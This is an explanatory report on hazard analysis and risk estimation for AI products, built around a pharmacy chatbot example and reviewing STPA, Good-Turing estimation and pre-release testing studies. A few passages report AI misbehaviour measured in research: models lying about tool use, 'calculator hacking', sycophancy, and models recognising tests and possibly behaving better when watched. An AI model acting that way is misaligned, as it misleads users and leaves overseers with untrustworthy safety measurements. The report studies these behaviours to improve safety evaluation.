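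The next step is to list the hazards, the states of the system that could lead to these losses. The pharmacy cannot control what a customer swallows, but it has some control over what the customer has been told. Three hazards are enough here:

- **H1:** A customer has dosing information from the chain that is wrong for that customer (L1, L3).
- **H2:** A customer urgently needs advice about a medicine, and the chain has not given them a way to get it (L1, L3).
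- **H3:** The chain's systems show a customer's health information to someone else (L2, L3).

"The language model invents a dose" is a possible cause of H1, not a hazard. Analysts who recorded it as the hazard could easily miss that an accurate dose from a leaflet may be dangerous for a particular customer. "A customer asks about a dose" is not a hazard either, because customers have good reasons to ask and the chain cannot stop them. Leveson and Thomas make a similar point about aircraft. Being in the air can lead to a loss, but an airline can't treat it as a state to prevent.

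The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint on the whole system. H1 becomes the constraint that the chain must not give customers dosing information that is wrong for them. The analysts add that, if this constraint fails, the chain must find out and correct the information before it does harm. They deliberately don't specify yet how the chain will meet either requirement.

### Who controls what

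The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what can influence whom. Commands and advice go down the page, and feedback comes back up. In the pharmacy example it has four controllers:

- Head office, with the software firm, controls the chatbot by writing its instructions, choosing its data and updating it. The feedback is a monthly count of conversations and the customers' ratings.
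- The chatbot influences customers through its answers and can refer them to a pharmacist. Its only feedback is what they type.
- The pharmacist advises customers and labels their medicines, and can see their prescriptions but not their conversations with the chatbot.
- The customer decides what to take and when. The feedback is how they feel afterwards.

Every controller acts on a process model, which is its representation of whatever it controls. A person's process model is a mental model, while a software controller's is stored information, such as which branch the customer asked about. STPA can therefore treat a designer's mistake, a customer's mistake and outdated data in the chatbot in much the same way, as mismatches between a process model and reality. In each case, the analysts look for the feedback that should have corrected the model.

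Leveson and Thomas note that just drawing the diagram sometimes makes a flaw obvious. Here the pharmacist sees the prescriptions and the chatbot has the chats, but neither has both. Head office knows how satisfied customers are but not what they asked.

An arrow in the diagram shows that one party can send instructions or advice to another, not that the other will follow them. The chatbot may discuss doses even though head office has told it not to, and a customer may not bother to ring the pharmacist when the chatbot tells them to. Leveson and Thomas warn against confusing control with obedience, and much of the analysis involves working out what happens when people or software do not do as they were told.

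### Dangerous actions and the beliefs behind them

An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in particular circumstances. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways this can happen: a controller doesn't take a needed action, takes an action that causes a hazard, takes an action at the wrong time, or continues an action for too long or too short a time. They hold that these four cover every possibility, and they include actions of the wrong amount or in the wrong direction in the second.

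The description of an unsafe action must include the circumstances. A designer can test for "The chatbot gives the standard dose of ibuprofen to a customer who takes a blood thinner", but not for "The chatbot gives a dose that poisons someone", which includes only the result. The circumstances must also be the real ones, not what somebody believes them to be. Analysts consider beliefs next, when they ask why the action might happen.

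A missing action can be a hazard. For example, a customer asks a chatbot meant for opening hours how much of a medicine to take, and it does not refer them to a pharmacist. The designers wrongly think nobody will ask it about doses, so they have written no instruction or test for such questions. This belief can last long after launch, because customers who get a confident answer give the chatbot a good rating, and head office sees only the ratings.

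The chatbot's action is wrong when it tells a customer on warfarin the standard dose of ibuprofen, because combining ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, makes bleeding more likely. The chatbot appears on the page where the customer orders repeat medicines and greets them by name, so the customer thinks it can see their prescriptions and doesn't need to be told about the warfarin. A customer who knew that the chatbot couldn't see them might have mentioned the warfarin or asked someone else.

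An action can be hazardous because it comes at the wrong time. For example, a customer types that they have taken too much paracetamol and asks whether the nearest branch is open. The chatbot asks which branch they mean and what they want to buy, and only then tells them to get medical help. Its process model is wrong because it has classed the conversation as a stock enquiry. A paracetamol overdose can cause no symptoms at first, so a customer who feels well may also wrongly think there is no hurry and close the window before the advice appears.

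**An action can last too long.** The chatbot displays a notice that a pharmacist is available to answer questions, and the notice stays up after the pharmacist has gone home. The designers linked the notice to the shop's opening hours because they assumed a pharmacist is on duty whenever the shop is open. A worried customer then waits for a reply when they should be ringing an out-of-hours service. The opening hours are correct, and the chain bought the chatbot to tell customers about them. The hazard arises because a customer uses the information for a purpose the designers had not considered.

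The analysts turn each action into a constraint on whoever takes it, and each constraint needs a check:

| Constraint | Check |
|---|---|
| The chatbot must refer every customer who asks how much of a medicine to take to a pharmacist | Counter staff write down the dose questions they hear in a week, and testers put each one to the chatbot in several wordings |
| The chatbot must not present a dose as suitable for a customer whose prescriptions it cannot see | Testers ask for doses without mentioning their other medicines, and researchers ask customers what they think the chatbot can see |
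| The chatbot's first reply to a possible overdose must direct the customer to emergency help | Testers mention an overdose in the middle of stock enquiries and read only the first reply |
| The notice must disappear when the pharmacist stops taking questions | Staff compare the times of the notice with the pharmacists' rota for a month |

The checks cover what designers and customers believe as well as what the chatbot outputs. Counter staff can tell the designers what customers actually ask about, and interviews can show whether customers still think the chatbot sees their prescriptions. Testing the software alone would not change what either group believes. The constraints leave open the choice of safeguard, such as blocking dose questions altogether or connecting customers to a pharmacist.

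Leveson and Thomas would keep the dangerous actions on the list even though the chain warns customers, in a line under the chat window, that the chatbot does not give medical advice. STPA is a worst-case method, so the analysts assume that a safeguard may fail, and here the worst case is a customer who doesn't read the warning.

A hazard can also occur when the controller takes the right action but it has no effect. For example, the chatbot may refer a customer to the pharmacist, but nobody answers the phone for twenty minutes, so the customer gives up and guesses. Testers who read only the chatbot's replies would record this conversation as a success.

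To cover malicious use, analysts go through the same diagram and ask at each point how someone could fake, change, intercept or block the information. The man who pretends to be a customer's son is faking the feedback that the chatbot uses to identify the user. If the chatbot tells him that his supposed mother's antidepressants are ready, the result is H3.

### Why failure-by-failure methods miss these cases

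Older hazard analysis methods mostly look for component failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the parts of a system, ask how each could fail and trace the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both methods let engineers combine the probabilities of individual failures into an overall figure, which System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does not provide.

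Engineers who used failure modes and effects analysis on the pharmacy's chatbot would probably list an outdated stock database, a website that goes down and a language model that gives the wrong opening hours. They could well miss the customer on warfarin, because no component fails in that case. The chatbot quotes the leaflet correctly, the login page correctly greets the customer by name, and the stock database is not involved. Careful engineers might think of the case anyway, but the method would not lead them to it.

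Leveson and Thomas give real examples of the same problem. In one, some US Navy aircraft were carrying missiles from one place to another. As a test plan required, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

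A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's movement triggered the devices, as designed, and tow trucks had to remove the cars at the other end.

Calculated probabilities can also make a hazard seem less likely than it is. The maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Leveson and Thomas argue that such calculations require failures to be random, and that human behaviour and software flaws are not. For example, the chatbot may give a standard dose every time a customer doesn't mention taking warfarin, and customers will keep leaving it out for as long as they think the chatbot already has this information.

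Leveson and Thomas go further, writing that in every comparison with the older methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, in much less time and for much less money. They are promoting their own method, though, and the handbook supports the claim only by pointing to presentations at STPA workshops, without giving figures. The argument that failure-based methods miss harm from working parts is convincing without this claim, but it is much less certain that STPA always finds everything the others do.

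### Evidence from AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three AI systems. The first was a statistical model being developed in the Netherlands to warn doctors of blood infections in premature babies. The second was a learning system in Canada meant to choose insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human deciding each time. In the third case, artists used image generators to plan videos.

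The lead author analyzed all three systems but had more information about some than others. For the infection warning, it came mainly from a published paper and a meeting with the developer. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month. The analysis of the image generators used eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The team drew nine control diagrams, three for each system, and turned what they had learned into PHASE, a guideline for people without training in system safety. Four graduate students tested a draft of the guideline.

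Rismani and colleagues found that the steps of STPA worked for AI with few changes. The main difference was in the losses, which for the image generators included loss of creativity and diversity as well as of quality and reputation. They recommend using published lists of AI harms and consulting the people affected, since engineers are unlikely to think of all these losses themselves.

Two of the findings directly concern mental models. A doctor who does not understand why the infection warning has gone off may order the wrong test or make the wrong diagnosis. The people who build a model often use data that another team collected earlier, and the two teams have no way to correct each other's assumptions. In the second case, the mismatch is between two groups of designers, and it exists before any user has seen the system.

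The study shows that STPA can produce a plausible list of hazards for three quite different AI systems, none of which was an AI agent. The team did not run another method on the same systems or compare the hazards with later incidents, so the study doesn't show that STPA's list is better than another method would give. Feedback from four students improved the wording of the guideline, but that is too few people to establish how well newcomers would analyse a real product.

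*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard analysis of MammoBot, a robot in development with two arms that support patients who cannot hold the position needed for a breast X-ray. Staff can't hold them because of the radiation. The team developing the robot planned the procedure with radiographers, engineers and representatives of people with spinal injuries. They then used SHARD to look for technical and procedural deviations, and STPA to analyse the interaction between people and the robot. In SHARD, a relative of the older HAZOP method, analysts ask what would happen if each service came early, late, wrongly, unprompted or not at all.

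Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state, rather than from broken parts. The team responded with requirements that make safety depend less on people acting at the right moment or reading the robot correctly. A patient would meet the robot only about once every three years, so she would have little chance to correct her understanding of it through experience. Designers of systems used this rarely have to assume that most users are beginners.

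This is better evidence that STPA can influence a design than that it makes a product safer. The team has tried the MammoBot prototype on a weighted mannequin and on a team member. Nobody yet knows whether real patients would encounter the listed hazards or others. Stefanakos and colleagues also used two methods together, which was more cautious than relying on the claim that STPA finds everything.

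### When nobody can read the rules

Analysts can look up the rules that an ordinary machine's controller follows. An aircraft's braking computer, Leveson and Thomas's main example, applies the brakes under conditions that its engineers wrote down. A language model has no such written conditions for when it gives a dose, so analysts cannot find the dangerous cases by reading its design.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem in a drone that learned to fly by trial and error in simulation. It keeps STPA's losses and hazards but replaces much of the reasoning about causes with experiments. It divides the flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and systematically varies the conditions in each phase, for example by adding wind of up to 40 miles an hour, blocking up to half of the drone's view or delaying its sensors. Designers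 can use the failures to identify where the drone is safe to fly and which conditions to include in further training.

The same approach would suit the pharmacy. Testers would use STPA to identify a hazard to look for, such as the chatbot giving dose answers to customers who take medicines they haven't disclosed. They would then vary the medicine, the wording and the length of the conversation to find out when such answers appear. But experiments cover only the conditions that testers think to vary. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee and that people still have to interpret the results manually. Deciding how much to trust the chatbot with untested questions requires estimating probabilities.

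### The limits of the method

The designers' mental model can also distort the hazard analysis. A team convinced that its chatbot deals only with stock might list "a wasted journey" as the worst possible loss. Because every hazard has to be traceable to a listed loss, no later step would lead the team to the warfarin. STPA gives analysts a structure for asking what people might wrongly believe, but the answers have to come from other sources, such as counter staff, customers, conversation logs or incidents at other companies. An analysis written entirely by the system's designers is likely to repeat their mistakes.

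For the same reason, different analysts may reach different results. Rismani and colleagues accept that analysts' values and assumptions affect the outcome, and call for industry standards that define a good analysis. None of these studies had two teams analyse the same AI system independently, so they don't show how much the results would differ. Leveson and Thomas's rules about wording and traceability should make the differences easier to see. A reviewer can look for losses that a team left out, which is harder if the team has only given the system a score.

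Leveson and Thomas say STPA takes fewer resources than the older methods, while Rismani and colleagues warn that it takes expertise and time. Both may be right, because STPA could take less work than a full fault tree analysis of an aircraft but more than most companies now do before they launch a chatbot. The work also grows quickly with detail. If the pharmacy's diagram had 12 control actions and the analysts considered each of the four types in 10 sets of circumstances, they would have to examine 480 combinations. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a simple diagram and no more than about seven to ten hazards, then adding detail where needed.

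Rismani and colleagues point out that a poor hazard analysis can reassure outsiders or justify an unsafe design. A long table of constraints looks thorough even if the people who wrote it never spoke to a customer.

General-purpose models are the hardest case. The AI Act defines such a model partly by its ability to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", so hardly any innocent use counts as unintended, and the term no longer helps the developer find hazards. STPA is also hard to apply, because whether an action is dangerous depends on the circumstances, and nobody could list all the circumstances in which a general-purpose model might be used. Barrett and colleagues advise developers of these models to assess a wide range of uses early, before they know which products will be built on the model, and to decide which categories of use to prohibit or treat as high-risk. This advice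 is sensible but much less precise than the pharmacy's table.

The analysis becomes manageable again when a deployer gives the model a particular job. The pharmacy chain knows its customers, its medicines and its pharmacists' working hours, none of which the model's developer could have considered. But the chain does not know how reliably the model follows an instruction to avoid dosing advice, particularly late in a long conversation or after an update. The developer is better placed to find out. Neither could complete the analysis alone, so the developer would have to tell the chain what it has tested and how it assumes the model will be used, and the chain would have to report what customers ask.

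## How can risk be estimated for inputs that no test contained?

A hazard analysis can show how harm might happen, but not how often. Tests give a failure rate only for the kinds of input they contain. To estimate the risk from other inputs, a developer needs to know how much of the system's real use falls outside the tests and how often the system fails there. Records of real use give a reasonable estimate of the first. The failure rate is much harder to estimate, and sometimes it is safer to design the system so that nobody has to rely on a guess at it.

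### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean run would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. Any higher rate would produce a clean run even less often, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For *n* clean tests, the bound is roughly 3/*n*:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

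Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. It also works for subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence. If only 150 of the 3,000 tests involved children, the bound for children is 2%, twenty times the bound for all the tests together.

The bound holds only if the tests are independent random draws from the deployment distribution and the testers would have noticed a failure. When a trial has found no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. OpenAI could have run any number of launch tests on its April 2025 update without learning how often the model was sycophantic, because none of the tests tracked sycophancy.

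Tests that developers choose by hand aren't a random sample of the inputs a system will receive. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem for self-driving cars. Engineers often test difficult scenarios because these seem likely to reveal faults, but even if a car passes them all, its crash rate is still unknown. To estimate it, engineers also need to know how often each scenario occurs on the road.

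Finding many faults does not necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing a hundred of these prevents about one failure every 50 years, while repairing a single bug that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many. Random tests tend to find the common faults first, but using them to estimate the risk of rare harm can take a very long time. *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to establish, with 95% confidence, that it kills people less often than human drivers do.

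### Covered and uncovered inputs

Let *u* be the share of real requests that are of kinds missing from the tests. The overall failure rate is then a weighted average:

$$R=(1-u)\,r_{\text{covered}}+u\,r_{\text{uncovered}}$$

Suppose *u* is 5%, and the system fails on 0.1% of covered requests and 10% of uncovered ones. The total is 0.095% + 0.5%, or about 0.6%. That is nearly 6,000 failures per million requests, and 5,000 of them come from the uncovered 5%. More work on the covered requests would therefore achieve little:

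| Change | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|
| None | 5,950 |
| Halve the failure rate on covered requests | 5,475 |
| Halve the share of uncovered requests | 3,475 |
| Halve the failure rate on uncovered requests | 3,450 |

The failure rate on uncovered requests is the least certain number in the formula, because testing a new kind of request makes it a covered one. A developer could estimate the rate from past experience. If the system failed on 10 of the last 100 new kinds of request the first time anyone tried them, 10% is a reasonable guess, provided the next new kinds are about as difficult. The total would be 0.15% if the rate were really 1%, and 2.6% if it were 50%.

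The cautious alternative is to assume that the system fails on every uncovered request, which here gives a total of about 5.1%. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) explains a similar bound that software testers use. If testing has found no bugs so far, the chance that the next input reveals one can't be higher than the chance that it makes the program do something new. The bound works less well for a language model, which may get a familiar kind of question right once and wrong the next time.

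### Estimating the uncovered share

If the developer wrote the tests without looking at the system's logs, *u* is easy to estimate. Someone takes a random sample of logged requests and counts those of a kind that no test covers. If there are 500 in a sample of 10,000, *u* is about 5%.

The developer will probably then write tests for those 500. Every request in the sample now matches a test, but the next users will still ask things that nobody in the sample asked. The Good-Turing method, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates how often this will happen. It divides the number of kinds that occur exactly once, $f_1$, by the number of requests:

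$$\hat{u}=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

If 200 of the 10,000 requests are each the only one of their kind, about 2% of further requests should be of new kinds. This is because a request picked at random from the 10,000 would have been new if it had arrived last only if no other request was of the same kind, which is true of 200 in 10,000. With *u* at 2% and the same failure rates as before, the system would fail about 3,000 times per million requests.

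The estimate is slightly too high on average, but *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) limits this bias to 0.02 percentage points for 10,000 requests. Chance can cause larger errors, though a guarantee in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) implies that at least 95% of samples this size will give an estimate within about 5 points of the truth, whatever the mix of requests. Typical errors are much smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/*n*, which corresponds to an error of 0.8 points here. An estimate of 2% is therefore good evidence that the true share isn't 10%, but the true share could still be 3%.

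A conversation can contain several kinds of request. If one customer asks five questions that nobody else has asked, counting questions adds five to $f_1$ for a single conversation. Testers have the same problem when they count the parts of a program that each test reaches. In an example from Lee and Böhme, the first test reaches 23 parts, so the formula gives an impossible probability of 23. The solution is to count the tests, or conversations, that contain at least one thing seen nowhere else. On real programs, a version of this reduced the typical error to a fifth of its previous size.

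### Deciding what counts as a new kind

The result depends heavily on how the developer sorts requests into kinds. Almost every long message is new if only identically worded requests count as the same kind, but almost none are if the kinds are as broad as "questions about medicines".

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows that dividing data into finer kinds can leave more of it in kinds with few examples. The paper uses 1,533 five-second recordings of 14 activities, taken from motion sensors worn on the body. Splitting the activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement produced 78 kinds, and more of the data then belonged to kinds with few examples. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data belonged to kinds seen fewer than five times. The figure was similar for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis.

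The matching 95% probably has more to do with sorting small datasets into many categories than with the general problem Pal and colleagues take it to show. They also calculated these figures from the observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to any category that never appeared, so the results are not Good-Turing estimates. The sensor experiment is still a good warning that broad categories can hide gaps in the tests.

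A sensible rule is to group two requests only if they need the same answer and the system's performance on one is a good guide to its performance on the other. But the logs may not contain the information needed to apply this rule. At the pharmacy chain, a customer on warfarin and a customer who takes no other medicine can type the same question about ibuprofen. In the log, both look like one common, well-tested kind of request, so the Good-Turing method doesn't reveal a gap in testing. The analysts know about the difference only because their hazard analysis included the customer's other medicines, which is a good reason to do that analysis before counting requests.

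Logs can also leave out what kind of failure occurred. For example, a log that records only "four failures" doesn't show how often the pharmacy's chatbot referred a customer to a pharmacist unnecessarily and how often it failed to refer one who needed it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies the same problem in software that decides whether to interrupt a self-driving car's plan. It finds that engineers who lack this detail can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data cautiously.

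### When the estimate stops applying

The Good-Turing method assumes that requests are independent draws from one fixed mix, but real requests rarely are. One customer may send forty messages about the same problem, and a news story about a drug recall may prompt thousands of similar questions in a day. To help with this, the developer can count customers instead of messages in the first case and compare several weeks of logs in the second.

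A product change is more serious. If the pharmacy lets customers upload photographs of their tablets, every request with a photograph is new, and the old text-only logs can't show how many there will be. Changes to the model don't directly alter *u*, but they make the measured failure rates outdated. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) therefore treats a self-driving car's failure rate before and after a major update, or a move to another country, as two separate unknowns. Good earlier results can still count as evidence about the later rate, but they are weaker evidence than they would be if nothing had changed.

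The method fails against an adversary. Ordinary customers might send new kinds of request 2% of the time, but an attacker looks for them, learns from each refusal and can share whatever works. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same difficulty with automated testing tools that use earlier results to find failures. Their later inputs depend on the earlier ones, so the usual statistics need correcting. A tester can record how the tool chose its inputs, but nobody has such a record for an attacker.

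### Known and unknown hazards in car safety

Car engineers have a standard for this problem, ISO's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448. It covers harm that happens although nothing in the car has broken. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives two sources of such harm, incomplete requirements and the technical limits of the system. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. With invented examples, the four groups are:

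| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car ahead slows down on a dry motorway, and the software brakes in time | A truck crosses the road in front of a system that can't detect crossing traffic |
| **Unknown** | The software would correctly handle an odd-shaped trailer that nobody has tested | The software would mistake a reflection on a wet road for a lane marking, but nobody has seen this happen |

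Testing moves scenarios from the bottom row to the top. When a test car follows the reflection, the engineers learn about the hazard and can change the software or stop it from operating on wet roads. If the change works, the scenario is no longer hazardous. Engineers keep looking for unknown hazards until the remaining risk is acceptably low.

Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the size of a group reflects how many scenarios it contains, not how much risk they pose. One common, deadly scenario can pose more risk than a thousand rare, mild ones. Engineers must evaluate known hazards individually, but they need statistical evidence for unknown ones. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the SOTIF standard doesn't specify how to measure the number or probability of hazardous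 scenarios, though it suggests 16 ways to evaluate the remaining risk.

A hazard should count as known only if the people who can change the design know about it. Uber's trainers knew about jaywalkers, but its software did not allow for them.

The ISO standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but not cyberattacks. This is sensible because statistical estimates work badly against attackers, but a company then needs a separate analysis of cyberattacks. The standard also requires a company to have a plan, before it releases a car, for monitoring the car on the road, because new hazards may appear and traffic rules may change.

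### Evidence from real use

As *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes, only large-scale use can provide enough evidence that self-driving cars are safe, but a company would like that evidence before it allows large-scale use. Companies usually respond by increasing exposure gradually.

*Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes two common methods for testing a new model on real inputs. In a shadow deployment, the new model receives the same inputs as the old one, but its outputs have no effect. In a canary release, the new model handles a small share of real traffic, which grows if the results are good. A shadow deployment is safer, but it can't show how users react to the new model's answers because they never see them. Much of what can go wrong with a chatbot depends on those reactions.

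The rule of three gives a rough guide to how fast a canary release can grow. After 10,000 requests without a serious failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, so the next 10,000 should produce at most about three serious failures on average. If those requests also produce none, the bound for the next 20,000 is again about three. The company can keep doubling in this way, and ten doublings take it from 10,000 requests to about 10 million. If it went straight from 10,000 to 10 million, the bound would be about 3,000 failures. Salako and Muhammad describe a more careful version for self-driving cars by Bishop and colleagues, in which each period of safe operation justifies a limited amount of further use.

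This works only if the company notices failures before the next stage and does not change the model between stages. The early users also have to resemble the later ones, but volunteers in a pilot are often keener and better informed than the general public. A two-week pilot can't reveal harm that takes months to develop.

Developers can also study how people already use their products. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) uses AI models to find patterns in millions of conversations without people reading them. A model first summarises aspects of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. The system then groups similar conversations and describes each group, and another model checks the descriptions for private information. This can reveal uses that the designers never thought to look for.

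Clio also removes small groups to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from the system, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a group small enough to remove. The Good-Turing method relies on the number of kinds of request that occur only once, which are the first to be removed. A developer could have the software count them before removing them, without showing anyone what they contain. An analyst who reads only the finished summaries will still underestimate how varied use is.

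Incident reports can reveal a hazard that no test or usage summary included, but, as with the workplace incidents, they don't give its rate. Detectors of unfamiliar input score how much each request differs from the training data, so the system can refuse the strangest ones or pass them to a person. Pal and colleagues point out that such detectors score one input at a time and don't measure how much of the deployment distribution the data covers poorly. If rare requests were already rare in the training data, software that monitors for distribution shift can correctly report no change while the model continues to fail on them. Neither method would flag the question from the customer on warfarin, because it looks completely ordinary.

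### How well have pre-release tests predicted real behaviour?

OpenAI has tested this by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write another. An AI grader then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same grader on real traffic and compared the rates of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

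In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), simulated deployment was tested on kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. On the subset where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, while OpenAI's usual tests with deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5.

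But for GPT-5.4, the only model for which the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour that changed substantially, and worse on most of the others. The researchers had also updated their method after the model's release, so this was not quite a true forecast.

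The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the tools behaved. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to isolate the effect of changes in what users asked, the largest error from these changes was a factor of about 2.5.

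This suggests that recent conversations are a good guide when one model replaces a similar one. They are a much weaker guide to a product with a major new ability, as the researchers acknowledge, because people would use it differently. Replaying a conversation also keeps the user's messages fixed, so it can show that a model gives worse medical advice, but not whether users leave out more symptoms because they trust the new model more. Replays would therefore have missed much of what went wrong in the British medical trial.

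Another disadvantage of ordinary tests is that models can often recognise them. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will be too low.

Outsiders can also use the method, but less accurately. Williams and colleagues repeated the study with 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 in WildChat, a public collection. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. That is surprisingly good for conversations that old, although they also came from users of OpenAI's models.

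OpenAI doesn't expect to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages by replaying conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly at Anthropic, describes a method for rarer failures. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a prompt that produces a safe answer in one test may still have a one in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful one. The researchers estimate this chance for every prompt in a small test, then look at how quickly it rises among the most dangerous prompts.

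Suppose the most dangerous 1% of prompts each have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous 0.1% each have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. As powers of ten, these chances have exponents of −4 and −3, so the exponent moves a quarter of the way to zero. The method assumes that this happens again with each further tenfold increase in rarity, which gives −2.25 and then about −1.69. The worst prompt in 100,000 would therefore have roughly a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer, even if every answer in the test was safe.

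When the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their tests of the single worst prompt, the method underestimated the danger about a third of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but an ordinary test of 900 prompts might give no warning. The researchers simulated deployment with a larger set of prompts that an AI model wrote in the same way as the first set, so the results don't show how well the method would predict the behaviour of real users. The method also assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution.

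### When a design constraint is better than an estimate

Some failures are too rare for any practical test to find reliably. A developer who replays a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure. But a service with a billion conversations a month would have about 100 such failures every month. If each one could kill someone, the developer needs a way to prevent the harm that doesn't depend on knowing the rate.

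An estimate is also a poor basis for a decision when the decision depends on its least certain part. In the earlier example, the total failure rate was between 0.15% and 2.6%, depending on a guess about uncovered requests. If the pharmacy chain would accept 0.15% but not 2.6%, calculating the total more precisely won't help. More precise calculation also won't help when attackers choose the inputs, or when a new ability makes the old logs irrelevant.

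Design constraints can limit the harm from inputs that nobody has thought of. If the pharmacy's chatbot has no access to prescription records, it can't reveal them, however a customer words the request. Nobody has to estimate how often customers would trick it into doing so. Similarly, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) notes that the part of a self-driving car that brings it to a safe stop can be simple enough to work without machine learning, so engineers can check it by conventional methods.

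Not every constraint removes the need for statistics. If the chain blocks messages that contain the name of a medicine, customers will still misspell names or write "the white pills my doctor gave me". The block misses messages like these, so somebody has to estimate how common they are.

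## Which measures bring the models closer or make the gap less dangerous?

The most dependable measures work even when the user's beliefs are wrong. Safety engineers therefore change the design first, then add guards against the remaining dangers, and only then rely on informing users. Informing users can bring their mental models closer to the actual system only under certain conditions. The designers' model needs correcting too, mostly by people outside the design team.

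### Why information comes last

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises the writers of safety standards, sets out this order. Schuett notes that the draft AI Act's rules on risk management resemble it. He gives the example of a language model that produces toxic text. The developer would first try to fix the model with further training. If that was not enough, the developer would add a filter, then inform users about the remaining risk and, where appropriate, train them.

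For the pharmacy chain, a design change might be a chatbot that can only choose among approved replies about stock and opening hours. A guard might be a filter that recognises questions about doses and passes them to a pharmacist. The information would be the line under the chat window stating that the chatbot does not give medical advice. Suppose 1,000 customers ask about a dose that would be dangerous for them. If 40% read the line and three quarters of those act on it, 700 still rely on the chatbot's answer. A filter that recognises 95% of the questions reduces that number to 50, and the chatbot with approved replies reduces it to zero, although some customers will look for an answer elsewhere.

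Warning customers that the chatbot can't see their prescriptions works poorly because they have to notice the warning, understand it and believe that it applies to them. Some may well dismiss it as legal boilerplate because they already believe the chatbot can see them.

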